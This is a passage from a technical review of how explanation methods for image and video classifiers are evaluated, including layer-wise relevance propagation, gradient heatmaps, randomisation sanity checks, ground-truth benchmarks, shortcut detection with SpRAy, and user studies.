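| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 0.302 | 0.258 | 0.243 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 | 0.217 | 0.245 | 0.265 |
| Random | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |

LRP was clearly best at ranking patches, and the result is more credible because it comes from a group promoting a rival method. The table covers one size of VideoMamba, but LRP also ranked patches best for the other two. These scores come from tests that replaced the removed parts with an average colour. When the group also counted tests in which the model skipped the removed patches, LRP and READ had the best average ranks, with no significant difference between them.

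LRP was less convincing at showing which frames mattered. On Kinetics, it gave the first frame the highest relevance in 67% of clips, compared with 28% for READ and 6% expected by chance. The model's design favours this frame because one of its two scans runs backwards through the video, so the first frame enters the memory last and has faded least when the classifier uses it. But LRP still gave earlier frames more relevance on clips of noise. In the model trained on Something-Something, the correlation between a frame's relevance and its position in these clips was −0.72 for LRP and 0.07 for READ.

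Trędowicz and colleagues treat the preference for early frames as a bias of the explanation methods. It could also partly reflect the model's behaviour, since a model may depend more on the frames it processed last. The perturbation results don't settle this. READ ranked frames better on COIN and very slightly better on Kinetics, but LRP ranked them better on Something-Something, where it also favoured the first frame.

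COIN's annotators marked when each step of a procedure takes place. For the same model, LRP's highest-scoring frame fell within the marked step in 47% of clips, compared with 53% for READ and 44% for a random choice. In Something-Something, LRP's highest-scoring point in a frame lay inside a box around the hands or objects 90% of the time, compared with 81% for READ. But even always choosing the centre of the frame scores 70%, because people tend to film what matters in the middle.

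For video transformers, much of the published evidence consists of examples. In *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) applied Grad-CAM to a transformer that recognised tennis. In one clip the heatmap highlighted the moving rackets, and in another it highlighted the court and ignored the players. The second heatmap alone can't show whether the network or Grad-CAM was at fault. *TraCE* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to two newer video transformers, but only for illustration and not in any quantitative comparison. *Emoception* (2026) combines gradients with attention in a video transformer, but the transformer recognises changes in players' arousal, not human actions, from footage of their games.

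In *REVEX*, Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and MacKenzie (2024) ran removal and restoration tests on TimeSformer, a video transformer, and two other action-recognition networks. However, their framework is for methods that explain a prediction by removing parts of the video and observing the result. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) also takes this approach, covering up parts of the video instead of computing derivatives, despite its name. Scores for such methods don't show how well sensitivity analysis or layer-wise relevance propagation would do.

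Skeleton-based models receive the positions of a person's joints instead of pixels. *Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2018) represents the joints as a graph, with links between neighbouring joints and between successive moments in time. An attribution can then score the left elbow at a particular moment, which is easier to interpret than a patch of pixels. Testing the attribution by removing joints is harder, because setting a joint's coordinates to zero moves it instead of deleting it, which produces an impossible pose. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024) evaluates explanations of these models.

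No perturbation test seems to have compared SA directly with LRP on action recognition yet, whether for convolutional networks, transformers or skeleton-based models. The closest substitute is the VideoMamba comparison, which used integrated gradients instead of SA.

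## Whether heatmaps depend on what the network learned

The perturbation test measures how the class score responds to changes in the input. From about 2017, researchers also altered the network to see how the heatmap changed. They suspected that some heatmaps look convincing only because they trace the outlines in an image, which are there whatever the network has learned.

### A shift that the network cancels out

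Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, began with a change that should make no difference to an explanation. They trained a small ReLU network on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for the black background to 1 for the white strokes. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the biases of the first layer to compensate. If the shift adds mᵢ to input i, a neuron with the weights wᵢ and the bias b needs the new bias

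b′ = b − Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ

All hidden activations, class scores and gradients then stay exactly the same.

SA passes this test automatically because it uses only the gradient. Gradient × input and LRP with a zero reference point gave different heatmaps for the two networks. The toy network shows how this happens. Subtracting 1 from each input requires a bias of 5 at h₁ and no change at h₂, whose weights cancel.

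| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shifted input | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Squared SA score, both versions | 1 | 9 | 36 |
| LRP-0, original | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| LRP-0, shifted | 1 | 0 | −6 |

The class score is still 5, but the relevance of the shifted inputs sums to −5 and the new bias receives the other 10. LRP-0 gives no relevance to inputs of zero, which in the digit images were the background before the shift and the strokes after it. It could therefore mark only the strokes in the original images and only the background and the grey edges in the shifted ones.

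Kindermans and colleagues consider such an explanation unreliable. A viewer who doesn't know how the pixels were encoded can't tell what reference the heatmap is relative to. This practical problem remains even if one argues that a share of the output is always relative to some reference, as in the example of the two investments, and that the shift only changed the reference.

For LRP, the problem affects only the rule for the lowest layer. The hidden activations are the same in both networks, so the rules for the upper layers pass down the same relevance. The zᴮ rule, which Kindermans and colleagues did not test, compares each pixel with its lowest and highest possible values. These bounds shift with the pixel, so the scores stay the same. For the same reason, integrated gradients passed the test with a black image as the reference but failed with a reference of zero.

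PatternAttribution, which Kindermans had helped develop, also passed. It derives its reference point from the covariance between a neuron's inputs and its output, and adding a constant doesn't affect a covariance. Normalising the data beforehand would have removed this particular shift for many of the other methods too. But more generally, heatmaps can be altered while the predictions stay the same.

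### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made changes that should affect an explanation. They had noticed that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network at all. They proposed two randomisation tests to find out whether an explanation method does any more than that:

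- In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values and compared the heatmaps before and after. They started at the output and randomised one more layer or block at each step until the whole network was random. In a second version, they randomised a single layer and left all the others intact.
- In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of them right. Such a network has memorised its examples and can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network that learned the real labels.

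The experiments used Inception v3, a large photo classifier, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and items of clothing. Heatmaps were compared by the rank correlation of their scores, both with signs and as absolute values. For photographs, they were also compared by the directions of their edges and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

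| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |

When the heatmap values kept their signs, the rank correlation for gradient × input and integrated gradients fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The old and new heatmaps remained similar in absolute value, however, and people could still make out the bird in a photograph after several steps of randomization. To explain this, Adebayo and colleagues multiply an image by random numbers. The result still looks like the image because pixels with the value zero stay at zero whatever the network computes.

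The main comparison did not include LRP. An appendix plots the weight test for the epsilon rule on handwritten digits, but the text gives no numerical results. In ReLU networks, this rule is nearly the same as gradient × input, so the results for that method are a reasonable guide to the epsilon rule, though not to the z-plus or alpha-beta rules.

Even in an untrained network, the plain gradient can resemble the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides a single 3-by-3 filter over an image and adds up the ReLU activations. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neurons around it are active. Within a uniform area, the same neurons are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant there and changes only at edges. Some of the structure that viewers recognise in heatmaps may therefore come from the convolutional design rather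 than from training.

### Why positive-only rules lose the upper layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran the weight test on LRP and related methods. They found that a bug in the earlier code for guided backpropagation had kept its heatmaps unchanged even when the early layers were random. Guided backpropagation still failed with the code from the iNNvestigate package. Deep Taylor decomposition, the most common alpha-beta rules and PatternAttribution also failed, although PatternAttribution had passed the shift test.

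For the z-plus rule, they could also prove why. Passing relevance down one layer means multiplying it by a matrix:

R(lower layer) = Z · R(upper layer)

Each column of Z lists what fraction of one upper neuron's relevance goes to each neuron below. Under the z-plus rule, these fractions are never negative and add up to 1. In the toy network, the columns are (0.67, 0.33, 0) for h₁ and (1, 0, 0) for h₂. So x₁ gets between 67% and 100% of the total relevance, regardless of how the output divides it between the two hidden neurons.

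More layers narrow the range. For example, suppose every layer has two neurons and the columns of every matrix are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). One layer down, the first neuron gets between 40% and 70% of the relevance, depending on the layers above. Two layers down, the range is 52% to 61%. Five layers down, it is 57.0% to 57.2%, so the upper layers have almost no influence on the division.

Sixt and colleagues picture the columns as arrows that form the edges of a cone. Each further matrix produces arrows inside the old cone, so the cone shrinks towards a single line. They prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges in this way under certain conditions, such as that the matrices approach a limit and that no two columns are at right angles in that limit. The product then turns every set of relevances into a multiple of the same pattern. The last layer can still scale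 the heatmap or reverse its sign, but this hardly matters because viewers usually see a rescaled version.

Negative entries can prevent convergence, because subtracting one column from another can produce a vector outside the cone. In the toy network, LRP-0 gives x₁ only 40% of the total, which is impossible under the z-plus rule.

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the proof alone doesn't show how closely the directions of their relevance vectors converge. To measure this, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors in turn, passed each down through the network and compared the directions of the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same. They did this for 200 images in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network.

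| Method | Convergence |
|---|---|
| z-plus rule | Among the fastest; cosine similarity above 0.999999 even with six layers |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | At least 0.99 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 5, β = 4 | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50; noisy heatmaps |
| LRP-0 | None |
| DeepLIFT | None |

In DeepLIFT, positive and negative contributions can affect each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well.

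A network separates its classes in its upper layers, so convergence also affects class comparisons. Sixt and colleagues compared the heatmaps for the correct class and a random class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example, the z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

The z-plus heatmap still depends on the image and the lower layers, because both help determine the matrices. For example, Anders and colleagues compared their video network with an untrained one and found that the untrained network's deep Taylor heatmaps lacked the extra relevance in the first and last frames. The convergence result therefore does not make z-plus heatmaps equivalent to an edge detector's output.

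### What combined rules repair

Sixt and colleagues also tested two of the combinations that Kohlbrenner and colleagues had studied, with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule below them. On VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, the heatmaps did change when the weights were randomized, but mostly in how strongly each region stood out. The details within each region stayed the same. The signed rule in the upper layers can affect how much relevance the dog and the cat each receive, but the convergence in the layers below determines which of the dog's features appear in the heatmap.

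This fits the earlier finding that combined rules put more relevance inside the right object's box. It also shows a limit of that test, which doesn't measure whether the heatmap marks the right details inside the box.

The combination helped less on ResNet-50. This network has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7-by-7 grid. A few successive 3-by-3 filters cover the whole grid, so relevance from different regions mixes and the convergence affects the whole image. Another remedy is to subtract the heatmap of the other classes. This brings out small differences between nearly identical heatmaps, but according to Sixt and colleagues it doesn't remove the convergence.

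### The choice of task

A trained network and a random one can also produce the same heatmap because both respond to the same thing. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its image. A random network may well respond to the digit, and the correct explanation of a trained network highlights the digit too. Matching heatmaps may therefore be due to the task rather than the explanation method.

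They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what a random one responds to. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits and trained two networks, one to recognise the addition and the other the digit. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that mattered and gave visibly different heatmaps for random networks.

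These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But they don't show that it reflects the upper layers, because the trained and random networks differed in the lower layers too. The evidence is also limited to example heatmaps, and Yona and Greenfeld did not test LRP. They conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both methods pass when the task is suitable.

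### Noise and preserved information

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, most of whom had helped introduce LRP, began with a contradiction between two kinds of test. They replaced the highest-scoring patches of ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Yet guided backpropagation and LRP did poorly in the weight test. (ROAR does not separate the methods that converge from those that don't either, as Sixt and colleagues had noted.)

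Binder and colleagues offer two explanations. The first concerns the similarity measures. For two heatmaps A and B, SSIM compares corresponding patches:

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If one heatmap is pure noise, the covariance is zero on average and the SSIM is tiny. Binder and colleagues prove that, for given means and variances, no heatmap with a non-negative covariance has a lower expected SSIM. Adebayo and colleagues had measured an average SSIM of 0.0003 between gradient heatmaps and random noise, which would count as an excellent result in their test. Rank correlation has the same problem. A method can therefore do well because its heatmaps are noisy, and shattered gradients make SA and gradient × input noisy.

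This is a good reason not to rank methods by their SSIM. But the criticism of the z-plus rule still holds, because noise makes heatmaps less similar, and an SSIM close to 1 means that two heatmaps are almost the same.

Their other explanation is that randomising from the top preserves much of the network's behaviour, so a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can, whether its weights are learned or random. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into a random layer, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By their formula, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%.

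Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores before and after were strongly correlated, because much of the signal bypassed the random layer. The LRP heatmap also barely changed, as it should have given that correlation. A heatmap that changed completely would have been misleading.

They also tested a combination of LRP rules on VGG-16, with the zᴮ rule for the pixels, the gamma rule for the convolutional layers and LRP-0 for the fully connected ones. After they randomised everything above layer 12, the heatmaps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, but not the lake or the grass. A heatmap of the activations at layer 12 looked similar, which they take as evidence that the pattern comes from what the lower layers respond to. But they used LRP to produce that heatmap too, so convergence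 in the lower layers could also explain the resemblance. Changing the lake's pixels and recording the activations at layer 12 would be a more independent check.

These arguments also do not explain why the z-plus rule gives nearly the same heatmap for two classes. That comparison does not change any weights, and the network gives the classes different scores. Some overlap is expected because both classes draw on the same features, but a faithful explanation should show which features count for one class and against the other.

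Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should respond to a change in the network's behaviour. They recommend using the weight test only to decide whether there is an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest that starting the test with the lowest layers might be more informative, because this removes the strong activations that otherwise persist.

### Repaired versions of the test

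In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) turned these criticisms into two new versions of the weight test. In the first, they averaged each heatmap over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing heatmaps, and randomised the weights from the bottom layer up. Averaging made the gradient's heatmaps more similar, as expected if its good results came from noise. The results for LRP with the z-plus rule hardly changed.

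However, averaging changed the comparison only slightly. The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removed accounts for only about a tenth of the gap. Some noise may remain, but Hedström and colleagues found that using more than 50 copies made little difference.

The second version avoids comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex a heatmap becomes when the whole network is random:

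q = (ξ(random) − ξ(original)) / ξ(original)

Here ξ is the entropy of the distribution of scores, which is low if most scores are nearly equal and high if they are spread evenly over many values. Hedström and colleagues expect a random network to produce a less informative heatmap with higher entropy, so a positive q counts as a good result. The measure doesn't reward heatmaps that were already noisy before randomisation. But entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are in the image. If randomisation moved all the relevance from the dog to the grass without changing the distribution of scores, q would be zero even though the explanation had changed completely.

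Researchers also still use the original version of the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, uses it to check the heatmaps of a new image classifier. After randomisation, the heatmaps had little similarity to the original heatmaps. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which is more than the test can show.

### What passing and failing show

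A method that passes the test responds to the weights in some way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should satisfy. It isn't sufficient, because a method that drew a new random heatmap for every network would also pass, and so would one that used the weights to choose regions but always chose the wrong ones. SA's good results therefore show that its heatmaps depend on training, but not that they identify the regions a prediction relied on.

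How to interpret a failure depends on whether the randomisation changed the network's output. If a skip connection kept the output nearly the same, an unchanged heatmap may be correct. If the output changed but the heatmap did not, the heatmap can't explain the part of the output that depended on the randomised weights. It may still be useful for other purposes. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where a heatmap of low-level features may be enough because local signs of damage are predictive and there is little conflicting evidence.

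*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a similar defence of methods that change the rules of backpropagation. It proposes reading their heatmaps as the input information that went into a decision, rather than as a score for each input. This would help explain why such heatmaps can perform well in tests that remove patches but poorly in tests that randomise weights.

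*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes the failures of explanation methods to questions they were not designed to answer. This only partly excuses LRP, because its inventors designed it to show what makes an image a car, and a rule that gives the same heatmap for "car" and "bus" doesn't show that. Users can check for this problem on their own network, without randomising anything, by running a second backward pass for a competing class and comparing the heatmaps.

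## Known answers, hidden shortcuts and human users

Perturbation tests use images unlike the training data, and randomisation tests change the network. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing a task where they already know which part of the image matters.

### Questions about rendered scenes

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek use computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured objects on a grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" A good heatmap highlights that sphere and not its neighbours. The benchmark has 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 that are more complicated. The network answered 98.2% of the single-object questions correctly.

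Two measures compare the heatmap with the outline of the target object. Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that lies on the object. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels in the image that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels the object covers. Suppose an object covers two pixels with scores of 8 and 0, and the two pixels outside it score 1.5 and 0.5. The mass accuracy is 0.8, but the rank accuracy is 0.5 because one of the top two pixels is outside the object.

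| Method | Mass on target | Rank on target | Mass on target, large targets only | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, best combination of rules | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| LRP, z-plus rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| SA | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
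| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

LRP beat SA on every measure, but the gap in mass accuracy was much smaller for large targets. One would expect this if SA's errors come mainly from noise scattered over the whole image, since the same amount of noise matters less when the object is large.

Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its scores on the benchmark, which a user without known answers could not do. The settings made a large difference for some methods. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its reference and 0.27 with black. The best version of LRP used the z-plus rule in the hidden layers and the zᴮ rule for the pixels, as deep Taylor decomposition prescribes, while the epsilon rule in every layer did very poorly. But the z-plus rule alone, which has no settings to adjust, still scored 0.80, so LRP's lead over SA doesn't depend on careful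 tuning.

Which LRP rule does best depends on the test. In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) deleted a network's internal feature maps in order of relevance and found that the epsilon rule did best among the LRP rules. They still recommend the z-plus rule for image networks because it does better in tests with known answers.

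The good result for the z-plus rule is compatible with the finding that its heatmaps hardly depend on a network's upper layers. Arras and colleagues could not confirm that this weak dependence does any harm in their 12-layer network. The convergence proof concerns different relevances passed down through the same activations, whereas a new question changes the activations. The network also has only four convolutional layers, so relevance that reaches the right object has little opportunity to spread.

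Questions about colour show most clearly whether the network relies on the target object, because the answer is visible only on that object. For these questions, LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 and SA's was 0.49, almost the same as for all simple questions. A perfect score is not necessarily the right goal, though. To find "the tiny cyan sphere", the network may also have to rule out the other objects, and relevance on them would then be correct. It may also use shadows, which lie outside the outlines. Relevance on the background is harder to justify, and its share was 4% for LRP and 34% for SA.

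### Forcing a network to use a planted feature

A network can solve an artificial task without using every feature its designers planted. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both indicated the label. It reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A heatmap that ignored the centre would have been faithful to the network, but it would have scored lower when compared with the planted features.

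Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this problem by making the original image content unreliable. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then add an artefact, such as a watermark, according to the new label. With two classes, a network that ignores the artefact can expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

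If r is 0.5, the original content is useless, and a network with 95% accuracy must be relying on the artefact.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way to distinguish pairs of similar bird species. The artefacts were watermarks, blur, noise and changes in brightness or hue. For the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured what share of the absolute scores fell within the region that the artefact could alter. The share should have been close to 100%, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. On average, the best method, SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, put 69% of the scores in regions that covered 40% of the image. The study tested the gradient, which SA uses, but did not test LRP.

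This measure is stricter than necessary for a person looking for a watermark. If a watermark covers 5% of the image and its pixels score on average ten times as high as the others, it receives only about 34% of the total score, because small scores add up over the remaining 95%. A viewer would still notice it at once. More seriously, the methods often missed the evidence when the watermark was absent. Its absence was a good reason to predict the other class, but a heatmap has no obvious way to show this. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first train a network that must use a known artefact and check that their explanation method finds it.

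Researchers also disagree about what a correct heatmap should show. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in noisy images and tested sixteen methods, including LRP. Many often did no better than random scores or an edge filter. But the benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, and other pixels may also help a network predict the label.

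For example, let x₁ be a signal plus noise and x₂ the same noise alone. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. The second input, called a suppressor, contains no information about the label by itself, but the model uses it to remove the noise. SA gives both inputs a score of 1, and LRP-0 gives them x₁ and −x₂. These scores describe the model correctly, yet the benchmark would count the score for x₂ as an error. Its standard makes sense for finding which features are related to a disease, but not for testing faithfulness. This objection applies only to backgrounds in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, because independent noise in one pixel can't help remove noise from another.

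Zhang and colleagues set their networks' weights by hand, so there is no question of what the networks have learned. Their main network counts the pixels of several colours and reports the most common one, so every coloured pixel matters equally. However, a network built this way can behave unlike a trained one. Its colour detector has a sharp peak at exactly the target colour, where the slope jumps from positive to negative. The derivative is undefined there, so the sensitivity analysis score depends on how the software handles that point.

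### The horse and the copyright tag

Nobody knows all the features that a network could exploit in real photographs. Some are shortcuts, which predict the label in the data but are unrelated to the intended task. The best-known shortcut that LRP uncovered was in a classifier for PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Like the human action classifier, this one applied a linear model to Fisher vectors.

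Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) found in *Analyzing Classifiers* that the LRP heatmaps for horses often highlighted a copyright tag in a corner of the image. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The test photographs contained the tag too, so the problem did not show up in the classifier's accuracy.

The researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the classifier predicted "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap because they show directly that the tag changed the prediction.

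Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature salience* why such a check is necessary. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a random dog photo gets a higher score for "dog" than a random cat photo.

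| Training images | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had clearly learned the shortcut, since they did much worse when it stopped working. Clark and colleagues then measured how much importance five methods assigned to the watermarked area. These included the epsilon and alpha-beta rules of LRP, with the settings from the horse study. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark whether or not it had been informative during training. Its presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in importance, while the version of the training data explained at most 3%. A highlighted watermark is weak evidence that a network has learned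 to associate it with a class.

The heatmaps may still have been right. The networks trained without watermarks also did worse when most dog images had one, so the watermark influenced their predictions, apparently in favour of "cat", and an explanation that marked it as relevant would be faithful. The researchers also discarded the signs of the scores, which might have shown whether the watermark counted as evidence for or against "dog". They did not test SA, which produces unsigned scores.

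### Finding shortcuts in thousands of heatmaps

A shortcut may appear in only some of the images, so someone who checks a few heatmaps can easily miss it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to group similar heatmaps automatically. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. SpRAy works as follows:

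1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class and, if useful, shrink it to a lower resolution.
2. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ is, for instance with sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), and keep only the links between close neighbours.
3. Collect the similarities in a matrix S, and compute L = I − D⁻¹S. Here I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of S.
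4. Find the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. The entries for heatmap i in these vectors become its new coordinates.
5. Group the heatmaps by these coordinates and inspect some images from each group.

The eigenvectors reveal groups of heatmaps that have few links between them. If the heatmaps form two groups with no links between them, L has two independent eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0. Their entries are constant within each group, so all heatmaps in a group have the same coordinates.

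For the horse classifier, one group contained the images with copyright tags, while others showed horses with riders or hurdles. The analysis doesn't determine which of these strategies are legitimate, so a person still has to decide that a rider is reasonable context for a horse and a copyright tag is not.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested how well SpRAy finds shortcuts when few images contradict them. In most of their data sets, they used 1,000 images and made the shortcut agree with the label in 98% of the images of one or both classes. When they did this for both classes, only ten images per class contradicted the shortcut. The shortcuts included background brightness in drawings of squares, watermark opacity on photographs of faces and the colour cast of tissue slides from two hospitals.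 They used a variant of LRP that can also follow relevance through selected parts of the network.

SpRAy worked almost perfectly for the squares, but for four of the nine data sets it produced no usable grouping of all the images. It failed on both data sets in which a person's gender was a shortcut for hair colour. In one set of faces with watermarks, it put 30 images of people who were not smiling into the group with the more opaque watermark, but only 6 belonged there. This is surprising because SpRAy's original success involved a watermark, although in this set every photograph had one and only its opacity varied.

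In some cases, SpRAy grouped the images by a pattern other than the planted shortcut. For the tissue slides, it picked out images with a black bar, all of which happened to belong to one class. For hair colour, it grouped photographs by their background. Delzer and Bender count these cases as failures, but the network may have used the bar or the background, and they did not test whether it did.

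SpRAy also required more human work than its description suggests. Automatic grouping almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots. They had to try many settings, and the choice of layer from which to take the relevances mattered most. Clear heatmaps did not guarantee good groups, and sometimes poor-looking heatmaps worked very well. The researchers also knew which shortcut to look for, and someone without that knowledge would probably have done worse.

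Researchers then used SpRAy's groups to correct the networks. One method, RR-ClArC, estimates the direction in a layer's activations that represents the shortcut and retrains the network to be less sensitive to that direction. Another correction method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), doesn't need the groups. It changes images just enough to reverse the network's prediction. A teacher then judges whether each image's true class has changed, and the network trains on the altered images whose class hasn't.

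The results below are averages over the four combinations of class and shortcut, so that the rare images count as much as the common ones:

| Data set and shortcut | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, true groups | RR-ClArC, SpRAy groups | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces, watermark | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Tissue slides, colour cast | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
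| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 83.9% |

The uncorrected network for smiling faces had scored 94.0% on its validation images, which contained the same shortcut, but its average of 51.3% is barely better than guessing. RR-ClArC with SpRAy's groups improved that average only slightly, and it made the network worse on the follicles. P-ClArC, a simpler method that removes the shortcut's direction from the activations, improved the average in all five data sets with usable SpRAy groups. Most data sets had only two validation images of each rare kind, so the choice of the best settings depended partly on chance.

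CFKD did best on six of the nine data sets, but it alone had access to a teacher network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. Bender had also helped develop CFKD. The study is good evidence that explanations can help repair a network, but it doesn't show that LRP finds unknown shortcuts reliably.

Heydari and colleagues use a related kind of grouping to check individual predictions. They took a network that detects cars in drone footage of floods and grouped its training examples by how much relevance each feature map received. They found four strategies, for white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry vehicles. When the network mistook a roof window for a white car, the relevance of a feature for car windows was unusually high, and the system flagged the prediction as an outlier. The method is promising, but they give only this example and don't report how often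 the system misses errors or raises false alarms.

### What people learn from heatmaps

Even a faithful heatmap is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusions from it. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 participants to predict whether a network would recognise an object in a new image. The participants first saw example images with the network's results, and some also saw LRP heatmaps.

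Participants with heatmaps correctly predicted the network's output 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The heatmaps drew participants' attention to features the network responded to, but their predictions were still unreliable. One reason may be that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what the network detected there. If it highlights a horse's head, the network may have responded to the ears, the bridle or the contrast with the sky, and each would lead to different predictions about a new photograph.

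Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger study, with 1,150 participants. Its methods included gradient heatmaps but not LRP. Participants again had to predict a network's decisions. The heatmaps helped when a network relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves. On a harder task, with photographs that an ImageNet classifier confused, none of the methods helped.

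These results fit the horse case, in which the shortcut was a distinct object in one place. A person can recognise a copyright tag in a heatmap without understanding anything about the classifier. Inferring a general rule from highlighted fur is much harder. Neither study compared SA with LRP, so LRP's better results in automatic tests may not make it more useful to people.

### What attributions alone cannot establish

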